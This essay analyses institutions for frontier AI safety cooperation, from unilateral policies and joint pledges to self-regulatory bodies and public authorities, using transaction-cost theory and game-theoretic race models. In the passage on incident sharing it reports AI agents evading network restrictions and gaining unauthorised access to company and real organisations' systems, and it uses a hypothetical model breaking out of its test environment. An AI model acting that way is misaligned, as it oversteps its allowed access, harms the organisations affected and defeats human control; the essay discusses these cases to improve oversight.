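# Voluntary and hierarchical institutions for cooperation on frontier AI safety

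## The range of arrangements, from loose promises to central authority

The companies that train the most capable AI models compete with one another, but they also make arrangements with each other, outside testers and governments to keep those models safe. These arrangements range from voluntary to hierarchical. In a voluntary arrangement, each party decides for itself and can leave or ignore the terms without being sanctioned by any authority. In a hierarchical one, a central body, public or private, can make rules and other decisions for the parties and enforce them through inspections and penalties. Many existing and proposed arrangements fall between the two.

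A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The category changes as the technology advances, which makes it awkward to define in law. The law firm Piper Alderman reports in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the Australian government plans to regulate such companies. It reports that the government refers to "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability" but has not yet said where the threshold lies.

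Outside evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, test models or examine a developer's safety work. Public AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work for governments. Evaluators have little power over the companies they examine. They "can look and warn, but not stop" (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), developers grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

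### Why rivals might cooperate

In most industries, market forces, liability law and regulation push companies to make their products safe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that these pressures are all weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, regulators also lack information, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

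Competition makes this worse. If one company spends less on safety in order to move faster, it can expect to gain ground on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut too. Once all of them have cut, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been if none had, but their products are riskier. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better if none cut, yet each expects to gain by cutting. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly in September 2026 that the industry should slow its pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

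Joint gains are the benefits that parties get from acting together beyond what each would get alone. Here the gain is a lower chance of disaster without any company losing its rank. Companies that all keep up their spending on safety can still compete over research and products. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on first movers having at least a moderate advantage. Late entrants sometimes do better because they can free-ride on the leader's research and see the market more clearly. In those cases, companies are under less pressure to cut corners.

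Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- developers trust one another;
- they share large gains if all cooperate;
- a company loses little if others fail to return its cooperation;
- a company gains little by exploiting the cooperation of others;
- all of them lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

Several of these conditions concern opportunism, where a partner takes advantage of the arrangement, for example by withholding information, shirking, or dropping a promise once others have relied on it. Guarding against opportunism adds to governance costs, which are the whole cost of setting up and running an arrangement: monitoring, enforcement, lost freedom of action, and whatever the parties pay to win consent. How much authority developers and governments will accept depends on how they weigh joint gains, opportunism, and governance costs.

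### Three tasks

In shared evaluation, other developers or public institutes test a developer's models or receive the test results. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one version in July 2026. As the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release to a common standards body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.

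Incident sharing means telling other developers or governments about failures, near misses and vulnerabilities. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts for similar incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

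In third-party oversight, an outside evaluator or auditor examines a developer's models, controls or conduct. For example, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees.

### Five steps

Companies and governments can organise any of these tasks more or less tightly. The loosest form is a unilateral policy, a set of rules that a developer writes for itself, publishes and can change or withdraw on its own. Examples include Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct of September 2026, under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, and the scaling policies in which several developers tie their safety measures to their models' capabilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues value publication as a first move because a company can make it without anyone's agreement. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026),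 a review of several forms of AI governance, found that developers revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally and that self-reporting was the only check on them.

In a joint pledge, several parties sign the same text. The Dumfries House Principles are a very loose example. King Charles III launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others present. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" under the principles, and the backers do not intend them to shape future regulation.

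The Paris call for AI safety and security, from the previous month, is more definite. Six states and ten companies signed it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it. The White House Accord of September 2026 also belongs at this point in the range. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

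A standing forum adds an organisation that keeps working after the commitments are signed. The main example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Members can meet, share findings and refine common practices, and they learn how the others behave. *Beyond Training* (2026) counts the forum as industry self-regulation in a loose sense, in which participants set the standards and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies.

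A self-regulatory body with sanctions goes further, because it sets rules for its members and can discipline them. An industry runs or funds the body, often under a public regulator. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which describes itself as a not-for-profit self-regulatory organization that Congress has authorised to oversee securities brokers. As of 2022, FINRA covered more than 3,300 firms, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation*, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversaw FINRA. *Capital Markets and Securities Regulation* (Su, 2025) says the public gains efficiency and the industry's own information from this arrangement, but risks the body using its delegated authority to favour the industry. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, according to *Google,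 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

The most centralized arrangement is a public or international authority. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties", with technical expertise from its AI Safety Institute. All three tasks would become duties or conditions of doing business. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and rapidly notify the government of incidents. Piper Alderman cautions that the plan did not yet have a draft bill or a starting date.

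*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sketches an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise and monitor national rules. Those rules might include risk assessments and approval before a developer trains or releases a model.

A single developer can be subject to several of these arrangements at once. According to Tam's *United States*, the US federal government has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards, but a California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.

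### Four questions that place an arrangement

An arrangement's name does not reliably indicate its strength, since an "authority" may have no power over anyone and a "forum" could in principle expel its members. Four questions are more useful for judging strength: who writes the rules, who checks whether the parties keep them, who can compel a party that does not, and what a party loses by leaving. The answers below are typical, and real cases will sometimes differ.

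| Step | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can compel | What it costs to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy | The developer | The developer, or evaluators it invites | Nobody outside the company | Some reputation |
| Joint pledge | The signatories together | Mostly each signatory for itself | Nobody | Some reputation, and the goodwill of the other signatories |
| Standing forum | The members, over time | The members, informally | Nobody, though members can press one another | Shared information and a say in common practice |
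| Self-regulatory body with sanctions | The body, often subject to a public regulator | The body's examiners | The body, through fines, suspension or expulsion | Possibly the right to do business |
| Public or international authority | A legislature, a regulator or the states that sign a treaty | Inspectors, or evaluators the authority accepts | The authority and the courts, as far as the law or treaty allows | For a company, the market; for a state, the benefits of the treaty |

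Suppose that five developers, one of them called Norland, adopt a rule that any company whose model breaks out of its test environment must tell the other four within three days. A week before a product launch, Norland's engineers discover that a model has reached a contractor's computer, and the rule does not mention contractors.

Under a joint pledge, the five companies write the rule, and only Norland checks Norland's logs. Its managers decide whether the rule covers a contractor's computer. If they stay silent and the story leaks, Norland will be embarrassed, and the other companies may stop confiding in it. Norland can also withdraw from the pledge immediately.

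The same sentence could instead be a rule adopted by the board of a self-regulatory body. The body's examiners would be allowed to read the logs, its staff would decide whether contractors count, and a hearing panel could fine Norland for staying silent. If large customers or the government would deal only with members, Norland would lose most of its business by resigning.

The rule has the same wording in both cases. The difference is who holds the residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide what happens in situations the agreement does not cover. These rights matter a good deal because no agreement on a technology this new can list every situation in advance. The political scientist David Lake put them at the centre of his account of security relations between states. His *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (1996) uses them to define a continuum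 from alliances, in which each state decides for itself, to empires, in which one state decides for the others.

### Voluntary, private and non-binding

"Voluntary", "private" and "not legally binding" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An arrangement is voluntary or hierarchical depending on who can decide and enforce, private or public depending on who runs it, and legally binding or not depending on the status of its text.

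Britain's AI Security Institute is a public body, but its evaluation framework is voluntary, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). FINRA is private but thoroughly hierarchical. In March 2026, a member of Congress who thinks it has outgrown its role complained that it writes binding rules, investigates people, holds hearings, issues large fines and can permanently end careers (Rozen, 2026, *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes*).

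Legal force is a separate matter. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides it into three dimensions that can vary independently: obligation (whether a rule legally binds the parties), precision (how exactly it defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules). The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and precise, but it delegates almost no authority, and no central body can rule on whether a state has complied. On the first three of the four questions, such a treaty looks much like a joint pledge.

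Even a law that creates an authority may have little effect if the regulator lacks the staff, access or political backing to use its legal powers. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can still ask whether harder law changes behaviour.

A non-binding pledge can still have some legal effect. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that a company that breaks a public promise might face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. Enforcement would then come from a general law, and the other signatories would still have no power over the company.

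### Authority by consent and authority by imposition

Hierarchy can come about in two ways. The parties may create it themselves, as when states set up an international court, or a stronger party may impose it. *The Concept of Legalization* treats delegation as authority granted to third parties, and a later article, *The Concept of International Delegation*, also defines it as a grant. Lake, in *Beyond Anarchy*, gives the Soviet Union's informal empire in Eastern Europe after 1945 as a case of close control, and contrasts it with a looser alliance in which each state would have chosen its own foreign policy and form of rule. Both a court and an empire are towards the hierarchical end of the range, so we cannot tell from an arrangement's place on the range whether the parties agreed to it.

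A body that draws its authority only from its members' agreement can bind only those members. *Beyond Training* notes that it cannot reach a company that stays out, or someone who modifies a model with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Legislation can reach them if they fall within the state's jurisdiction and the state can find them.

The two kinds of authority often mix in arrangements between companies and governments. According to the Mercatus Center, an American broker's registration with the SEC generally takes effect only once it has joined a self-regulatory organization, so a broker that does not consent to join must leave the trade. Under Hassabis's proposal, participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The threat of regulation can affect consent even before participation is required,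 because a developer may join a body it dislikes if it expects government to impose worse rules on an industry that does not govern itself.

There is much less room to impose an arrangement lawfully between states, because no legislature has authority over the United States and China. An international AI agency would need each government's agreement, and each would want something in return. Belfield proposes offering access to the advanced chips that developers need to train and run frontier models.

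## How joint gains, opportunism and governance costs determine the choice

The theory behind the choice between loose and central arrangements began in the economics of companies, and Lake later applied it to states.

### Why companies buy some things and make others

A carmaker that needs engines can buy them from an independent supplier or make them itself. In 1937 Ronald Coase observed that his fellow economists could not explain which option a firm would choose. They assumed for some purposes that prices allocate resources and for others that managers do, and they took the boundary between market and firm as given. Coase wanted economists to explain this boundary by comparing the two methods. Economists now call the costs of making, adjusting and enforcing deals transaction costs.

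Coase's 1960 article showed that if bargaining cost nothing, people in a dispute over some harm would negotiate an efficient outcome whoever held the legal rights at the start. Under the same condition, rival AI developers could negotiate an end to a race without a forum or a regulator. Real bargaining is costly, which is why institutions matter.

Oliver Williamson turned this insight into a predictive theory. As Tadelis and Williamson (2012) explain in *Transaction cost economics*, buying works well for standard goods such as screws. If one supplier disappoints, the buyer goes to another, and neither side needs to care who the other is. This changes when someone invests in an asset that would lose value with any other partner, such as a machine that makes parts for a single car model, or staff who have learned one customer's systems. Williamson calls this property asset specificity. Many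 suppliers may compete for the original contract, but once the winner has made such investments, buyer and supplier depend on each other.

Dependence would do little harm if the contract covered everything. Nobody can write such a contract for a complicated product, because things will happen that the parties did not foresee or could not afford to plan for. If a lot of money is then at stake, one party may insist on the letter of the deal over its spirit. Courts are often too slow, or know too little about the business, to decide what the contract left out.

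Tadelis and Williamson put part of this argument into a simple model. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that a contract will need changing and, if it does, a 50% chance that the buyer will be unable to find another supplier. The buyer then faces the extra cost of adapting 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). If either chance were zero, the buyer could safely rely on the market, however high the other was.

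A company can reduce the danger by buying its supplier. Both then answer to a coordinator, who decides what to do when something unexpected happens. Tadelis and Williamson give the example of Boeing, which outsourced more of the work on its 787 Dreamliner than it ever had before. In late 2007 its suppliers had problems of their own, and the aircraft fell seriously behind schedule. Boeing eased the problem in 2009 by buying the fuselage supplier.

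Control also reduces efficiency somewhat and adds some bureaucracy. An independent supplier keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to save. A division of a larger company has less reason, which is partly deliberate, since a division that kept its own profits would resist the coordinator's instructions. For standard goods, these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of better coordination. As the assets become more specific, coordination becomes more valuable, until integration is the cheaper choice.

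Tadelis and Williamson argue that the merged company could not have the advantages of both merger and independence, because it could not credibly promise to leave the division alone except when stepping in would help. To keep that promise, the owner would have to pass on all of the division's earnings, intervene only when it expected a net gain, and share that gain as agreed, while the division would have to look after equipment it no longer owned. Nobody can fully verify any of this, and the owner controls the accounts. A central body for AI safety would have the same problem. Developers may doubt a regulator's assurance that it will use its powers only in emergencies, and the more they doubt it, the more they will want in return for their consent.

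Companies have also found ways to deter opportunism without merging. Gilson, Sabel and Scott use the term "contracting for innovation" for companies developing new products together under a mixture of written terms and informal understandings. Each company invests in learning what the other can do, and would lose that knowledge if it changed partners. These specific assets protect the relationship because both companies would lose by cheating, whereas Williamson's theory treats specific assets mainly as a source of danger.

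### Lake's application to states

In *Entangling Relations* (1999), Lake compares states that want security to the manufacturer and its supplier, according to a 2001 review of the book. A state that defends itself alone is like a company that makes everything in-house. Allies are like independent companies with a joint production agreement, and an empire is like a large corporation that has absorbed other companies as divisions.

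In *Entangling Relations*, Lake argues that the choice among these forms depends on joint gains, the expected costs of opportunism and governance costs. An expected cost is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a partner has a one in ten chance of deserting, and desertion would cause a loss of 200, the expected cost is 20.

In Lake's 1996 article, the expected costs of opportunism fall as hierarchy increases, because a partner that makes fewer decisions for itself has fewer chances to desert or cheat. Governance costs rise, because the dominant state has to supervise its partner and either compensate it for its lost freedom or coerce it. A state would therefore always choose an empire if it cared only about opportunism, and at most an alliance if it cared only about governance costs.

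Lake illustrates the theory with Europe after the Second World War. The United States led an alliance whose members kept control of their own governments, while the Soviet Union ran an informal empire of legally independent countries.

In Lake's terms, the United States and the Soviet Union faced different risks of opportunism and different governance costs. Western European governments feared the Soviet Union and wanted American protection, so they were unlikely to change sides, and ruling countries such as Britain and France against their will would have taken enormous resources. Soviet leaders had much less reason to trust their neighbours. Germany had attacked from the west in both world wars, and freely elected governments in Poland or Hungary might well have turned against Moscow. A loose alliance would therefore have left the Soviet Union at high risk of a very damaging loss. Control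 also took fairly few resources at first, because the Red Army already occupied much of the region.

As Lake says, the comparison is an illustration. The United States and the Soviet Union differed in ideology, geography and wartime experience as well as in the costs they faced, so two cases cannot isolate the effect of any one variable. A simpler explanation, that the Soviet Union took control because its army was in a position to, fits Eastern Europe just as well. The costs of the empire also rose as relations between Eastern European governments and their populations worsened, yet the Soviet Union kept it for about four decades.

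The book adds a case in which cooperation did not happen. After the First World War, the United States debated joining the League of Nations and reaffirmed its old policy of acting alone. After the Second World War, it committed itself to partners in Europe and Asia, and by the 1990s, when Lake was writing, it was building coalitions for particular purposes. A theory of how tightly states cooperate must therefore also explain when they prefer not to.

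### A rule and a worked example

We can write Lake's argument as a rule. Let h stand for the form of an arrangement. The net value of that form is

V(h) = J − p(h)·L − G(h)

where J is the joint gains, p(h) is the probability of opportunism under that form, L is the damage opportunism would do, and G(h) is the governance costs. The parties choose the form with the highest V, and they cooperate only if that value is better than acting alone, which we set at zero.

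The figures below are invented. Joint gains are 100 in every case.

| Form | p | G | V if L = 100 | V if L = 200 | V if L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary arrangement | 0.30 | 5 | **65** | 35 | 5 |
| Self-regulatory body | 0.15 | 25 | 60 | **45** | 30 |
| Authority | 0.05 | 50 | 45 | 40 | **35** |

When the damage opportunism would do, L, is 100, the voluntary arrangement is best, because the stronger forms add more in governance costs than they prevent in losses. At 200 the self-regulatory body is best, and at 300 the authority. The parties are indifferent between the voluntary arrangement and the body when 0.30L + 5 = 0.15L + 25, at L ≈ 133, and between the body and the authority when 0.15L + 25 = 0.05L + 50, at L = 250.

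J is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect which form is best, only whether any form is worth having. If we reduce J to 30 and keep L at 300, the voluntary arrangement is worth −65, the body −40 and the authority −35. The authority is still the best of the three, but the parties do better alone. With J at 30, they would cooperate only if L were below about 83, and then only through the voluntary arrangement. The absence of a central authority is therefore poor evidence that the parties trust each other, because they may distrust each other a great deal but gain too little from an authority to justify its governance costs.

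Greater danger does not always lead to more hierarchy either. Even under the authority, there is a 5% chance of opportunism, so with joint gains back at 100, all cooperation becomes unattractive once L exceeds 1,000.

The self-regulatory body is best only in the middle of the range, and it can easily stop being best even there. If its examiners can read a developer's records but cannot punish anyone, p falls only to 0.25 and the body is never the best choice. The parties then prefer the voluntary arrangement until L reaches 180 and the authority after that. An industry that sets up a weak body to avoid a strong regulator may therefore pay for an arrangement that neither its members nor the public want.

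The rule relies on some strong simplifications. It holds J constant, although an authority that covers every company might produce larger gains than a pledge that covers half of them. It also treats a 5% chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 50. A developer that would not survive the larger loss, or a government worried about a catastrophe, would probably accept a certain loss of more than 50 to avoid the risk.

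### What the variables correspond to in AI safety

Williamson wrote about factories and Lake about alliances, so applying their variables to AI requires inference. But most of the variables have features that an outsider could at least partly observe.

Joint gains are large when one developer's knowledge helps the others. OpenAI's disclosure of its incidents, for example, led Anthropic to discover its own. Gains are also large when several developers would otherwise pay separately for the same difficult test, or when a government evaluator knows things about weapons that a company cannot easily learn. They are smaller when a failure comes from a quirk of one company's software.

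The probability of opportunism depends heavily on what partners can see. A developer sees its own test results first, so it can run a test several times and share only the best result, or delay reporting a failure until the product is on sale. Such behaviour is harder to hide if an outside evaluator runs the test or can inspect records that the developer cannot alter. Opportunism also depends on commercial pressure, since a company that usually reports minor problems faithfully may behave differently in the week before a launch.

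The damage often occurs when information reaches the wrong people. A report on a security flaw can show a rival or a criminal how to exploit it, and detailed test results may reveal how a developer trained its model. Lost lead time is easier to measure. A competitor that learned about a model's capabilities at the start of Hassabis's proposed thirty-day review could use the month to respond. A developer that pauses while others secretly continue loses lead time roughly equal to the length of the pause. Some damage is permanent, because nobody can recall model weights once they have leaked.

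A developer and an evaluator create specific assets when they adapt to each other. If Norland, the invented developer whose model reached a contractor's computer, spends six months rebuilding its systems around one evaluator's software, the evaluator can then raise its fee or delay its approval because Norland cannot quickly replace it. If the evaluator has also spent six months training staff on Norland's models, Gilson and colleagues' argument applies, and each has a reason to treat the other fairly. But an evaluator that would lose half its income without Norland may be reluctant to publish bad news about Norland.

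The governance costs that an outsider could most easily observe are examiners' salaries, secure computers, legal advice and delays to releases. These costs may be high for an AI authority because few people can do the technical work and developers pay those people very well.

Centralisation can also increase the damage from opportunism. If a single body holds the unpublished test results of every frontier developer, one dishonest employee or one intrusion exposes all of them. In Lake's account, hierarchy lowers the expected cost of opportunism by lowering its probability, p, but the expected cost, p·L, can still rise if the loss, L, grows by a larger factor than p falls. A body that collects only what it needs, or that examines records on the developer's premises, avoids some of this risk.

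Arrangements can also fail for reasons other than opportunism. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson accepts that opportunism exists but argues that broken or badly performed contracts have several other likely causes, and that Williamson's focus on opportunism misidentifies why hierarchies exist. A developer may fail to report an incident because its monitoring missed it, or because its engineers understood the reporting rule differently. Fines would do little about either problem. A central body might still help by training people, writing clearer definitions and looking for patterns that individual companies miss, but it would then be useful more for improving coordination than for control.

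### Why the theory is hard to test

The costs in Lake's theory are those that leaders expected when they made a choice. Leaders seldom write these expectations down, and they have reasons to be less than candid about them in public. For example, a government is unlikely to announce that it wants control over an ally because it expects betrayal.

Researchers also see only the form that the parties chose. They can try to estimate what an alliance cost, but they cannot observe what an empire would have cost the same states in the same years. If an alliance has had no betrayals, its members may have been trustworthy all along, or its terms may have restrained them.

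Sovereignty, money, delay and the risk of war all enter the same sum but have no common unit, so a researcher can justify almost any result by choosing how heavily to weigh each.

Given these difficulties, an analyst might infer the costs from the choice, but then no choice could count against the theory. The analyst could attribute a loose pledge among developers to high governance costs, and a strong body to greater worry about opportunism. Economists had this problem long before Lake. Tadelis and Williamson quote a 1977 remark that appeals to transaction costs had acquired a "well deserved bad name" because some such cost could explain any outcome after the fact. They respond that a cost matters only if it differs between forms of governance and belongs to a framework that produces testable predictions.

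A fair test in AI would measure the variables before looking at which arrangements developers chose. A researcher could rank safety tasks by how much a leak would damage a developer and how easily partners could detect cheating, then check whether the riskier tasks had tighter arrangements. It would count against the theory if many tasks had large joint gains and a leak would be damaging, yet developers used nothing stronger than a pledge, unless independent evidence showed that governance costs were unusually high.

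Lake's later statistical work suggests that hierarchy can be measured and that subordinate states may get something for the authority they give up. *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) found that states in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less on defence, relative to the size of their economies, than other states. In a later book, Lake measured American-led hierarchy through military bases, exchange-rate links and dependence on trade. These studies do not establish that the parties chose the form with the lowest total cost.

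### Where frontier AI differs from Lake's cases

Lake's theory concerns pairs of states in which one is dominant and can end up governing the other. The dominant state compares the costs and takes the residual rights of control. No frontier developer is in that position. Rival developers would hardly accept OpenAI or Google as their regulator, so a central body would have to be a new organisation.

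In Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's property-rights theory, one party to a transaction acquires the assets and makes the decisions after integration. Tadelis and Williamson often have in mind a third party instead, a coordinator who wants the highest total profit. An AI standards body is closer to this coordinator, as long as it serves its members' common interest. If the largest developers fund it and choose its board, it may be closer to the Grossman and Hart case.

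With more than two parties, a single value of V is not enough. Five developers may gain 100 between them from a self-regulatory body while one of them loses 10. That developer will refuse to join unless the others compensate it, and the compensation is part of G. Another may want the body to exist but prefer to stay outside and benefit without contributing. Game theorists have modelled this problem, and experimenters have tested it with groups of volunteers.

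Larger groups also have advantages that a theory of pairs leaves out. In *Network Governance*, Bernstein studied companies that maintain long, highly cooperative supply relationships with very little help from the courts. They combine ordinary contracts, some hierarchy and trust, in a market where firms have many connections with one another. She argues that this network helps to govern the contracts and makes the other methods more effective. Word of bad conduct can reach a company's other partners, so cheating one of them puts several relationships at risk. The few frontier developers deal with many of the same evaluators, cloud providers and governments. These shared connections could lower p without any central authority, though the effect would be weaker for conduct that stays secret.

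Lake's theory fits public regulators less well. A legislature can create an authority whether or not each developer would gain from it. It can also consider people whom the developers' calculation leaves out. In the case where J was 30 and L was 300, the developers preferred to act alone. Suppose the public would gain another 70 from safer models. Total joint gains are then 100, and an authority has a net value of 35. A legislature that cared about everyone would create the authority even though the developers had no reason to.

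We can apply Lake's variables to the legislature's decision in this way, but doing so changes the theory. It no longer explains what the parties agree to, and it assumes that legislators pursue the general good, when real legislators also respond to voters, donors and rival departments. The original version remains more useful for relations between states, where authority still depends largely on consent.

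### Other explanations

If the leading developers set up a self-regulatory body next year, followers of Lake would look for evidence that the damage from opportunism had grown or that the body's governance costs had fallen. Other scholars would look for different evidence.

Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert's 2008 article *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* examines how far self-regulation by European industry depends on the threat of legislation. In the formula, this threat makes the value of acting alone negative. The developers in the earlier example valued a self-regulatory body at −40 and an authority at −35. If they expect a new law to leave them at −50, they will prefer either of these to waiting for the law, but they will still prefer waiting to a loose pledge, which they valued at −65.

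Unlike Lake's theory, this explanation predicts that companies will strengthen their commitments when a bill looks likely to pass and lose interest when it fails, even if joint gains, opportunism and governance costs stay the same. Companies may also write the commitments mainly to satisfy legislators. They would then publish promises on whatever subject parliament was debating, and put less effort into problems that worried their engineers but had attracted no political attention.

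Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) considers costs similar to Lake's but allows the parties more options. It describes hard law as binding, precise and backed by some delegated authority, and states can soften it along any of these dimensions. Softer terms are usually easier to negotiate and require states to give up less sovereignty. Developers might likewise adopt a very detailed testing standard that binds nobody, or a binding duty that no outside body interprets. Lake's single continuum from alliance to empire does not distinguish these combinations.

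The two accounts also disagree about uncertainty. Williamson, and Lake after him, see unforeseen events as a reason for partners who depend on each other to accept more central control. Abbott and Snidal think uncertainty can be a reason to choose softer terms, which the parties can revise easily as they learn from experience. If developers keep a testing standard voluntary while researchers disagree about what the tests measure, and make it binding once the science is settled, Abbott and Snidal's account explains the sequence better.

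Efficiency plays a much smaller part in explanations based on power. Verdier, in *The dilemma of informal governance*, contrasts two ways of studying international regimes. One, associated with the political scientist Robert Keohane, treats regimes as solutions to the transaction costs that states face without a world government. The other starts from the power of the leading states. If power determines the choice, the strongest parties will choose a form that suits them even when another would benefit the group more, and weaker parties may accept it because staying out would be worse.

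For AI, we should therefore examine the terms of an arrangement as well as its strength. The largest developers might support a standards body that requires tests too expensive for smaller competitors. They might prefer informal rules where they want to be free to exempt themselves. If different companies or countries became dominant, we would expect the rules to change even if the risks had not. Lake's theory includes a dominant state, but that state compares the costs of different forms, and the theory does not predict that the arrangement will sacrifice joint gains to protect the state's lead.

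The economist Douglass North adds another explanation, path dependence, in which earlier choices constrain later ones. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on institutions for AI agents, North saw institutions as formal rules, informal constraints and the ways people enforce them. He thought that how they change depends on their history and on the bargaining power of those involved. Like Williamson, he thought that people try to reduce transaction costs, but the two differ over whether an institution will adapt when its costs change.

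In the worked example, suppose the parties signed a voluntary pledge when L was 100, and L has since risen to 300. By Lake's rule they should replace the pledge, worth 5, with the authority, worth 35. But if it would cost them more than 30 to negotiate a new treaty, retrain staff and overcome opposition from people who benefit from the old system, they will keep the pledge. We would then expect arrangements to outlast the conditions they suited, and new bodies to copy familiar ones in neighbouring fields whether or not the risks were similar. A financial regulator might become the model for AI because officials and lawyers already knew how it worked. To check this, a researcher would need to find out which alternatives the founders considered and whether anyone compared their costs.

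## Models and experiments on joining an institution that can punish

Lake's rule compares the total value of different arrangements, but each developer decides for itself whether to join a safety body, and then whether to obey it. Each may prefer to benefit from the body without joining, so a body that would leave all of them better off might never form.

### When cooperation pays for a single developer

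Askell and colleagues describe the race between developers as a game with two companies. A company "cooperates" if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level and "defects" if it doesn't. What each company earns depends on both companies' choices, so there are four possible outcomes. The five conditions for cooperation concern the values of these outcomes and the company's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the other company cooperating.

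The figures below, which are invented, give one company's payoffs. The other company's are the same.

| | The other company cooperates | The other company defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | −6 |
| Defect | 14 | 0 |

A company does better by defecting whatever its rival does. It gets 14 rather than 10 if the rival cooperates, and 0 rather than −6 if the rival defects. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone cannot solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will cooperate still gains 4 by defecting.

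If an authority fines a company 5 for defecting, the second row falls to 9 and −5. A company now does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Trust matters in this game, called a stag hunt, because a company should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A fine above 6 makes cooperating best whatever the other company does, so the companies no longer need to trust each other. With a fine below 4, defecting is still best whatever the other does. Cooperation under a moderately strong authority therefore still depends on some trust between its members.

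Market forces and liability law can also reduce the reward for defecting. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because each can then gain more by defecting, which gives the others less reason to trust it. They also expect changes in trust to reinforce themselves, because when one company visibly trusts another more or less, the other should respond in kind.

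Repeated interaction makes cooperation easier, because a company that expects to deal with the same rivals next year has a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is much simpler than reality. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, can reduce safety unintentionally, and may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement.

### A race in which developers can commit themselves to safety

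In the example above, the authority could fine every company. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether punishing only the companies that had promised to be safe would be better.

Their model is a race between two players for a prize of 10,000. At the safe speed, the race takes 100 rounds on average. In each round, the players also divide 4 in income from their existing products, according to how fast each is developing. A safe player pays 1 per round. An unsafe player avoids this cost and moves one and a half times as fast. The first to finish takes the prize, and players who finish together share it. However, an unsafe player may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

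With these values, two safe players each earn 51 per round, which is 50 from half the prize plus 2 from income, minus the cost of 1. Two unsafe players finish sooner, so each would earn 77 per round if nothing went wrong. Multiplying 77 by the probability that nothing goes wrong gives the figures below.

| Risk of disaster | Each of two safe players | Each of two unsafe players | Unsafe player facing a safe one | Safe player facing an unsafe one |
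|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

The model has three regions, depending on the risk of disaster. At low risk, the two players do best if both are unsafe. At high risk, safe behaviour spreads without any help. Only the middle region needs governing, because both players would do better there if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. At a risk of 60%, for example, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones, the boundaries between the regions are at 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 33% and 78% when s is 1.5.

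Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculate their best move. Occasionally, a player tries a strategy at random. The researchers then calculate the share of time the population spends under each strategy in the long run.

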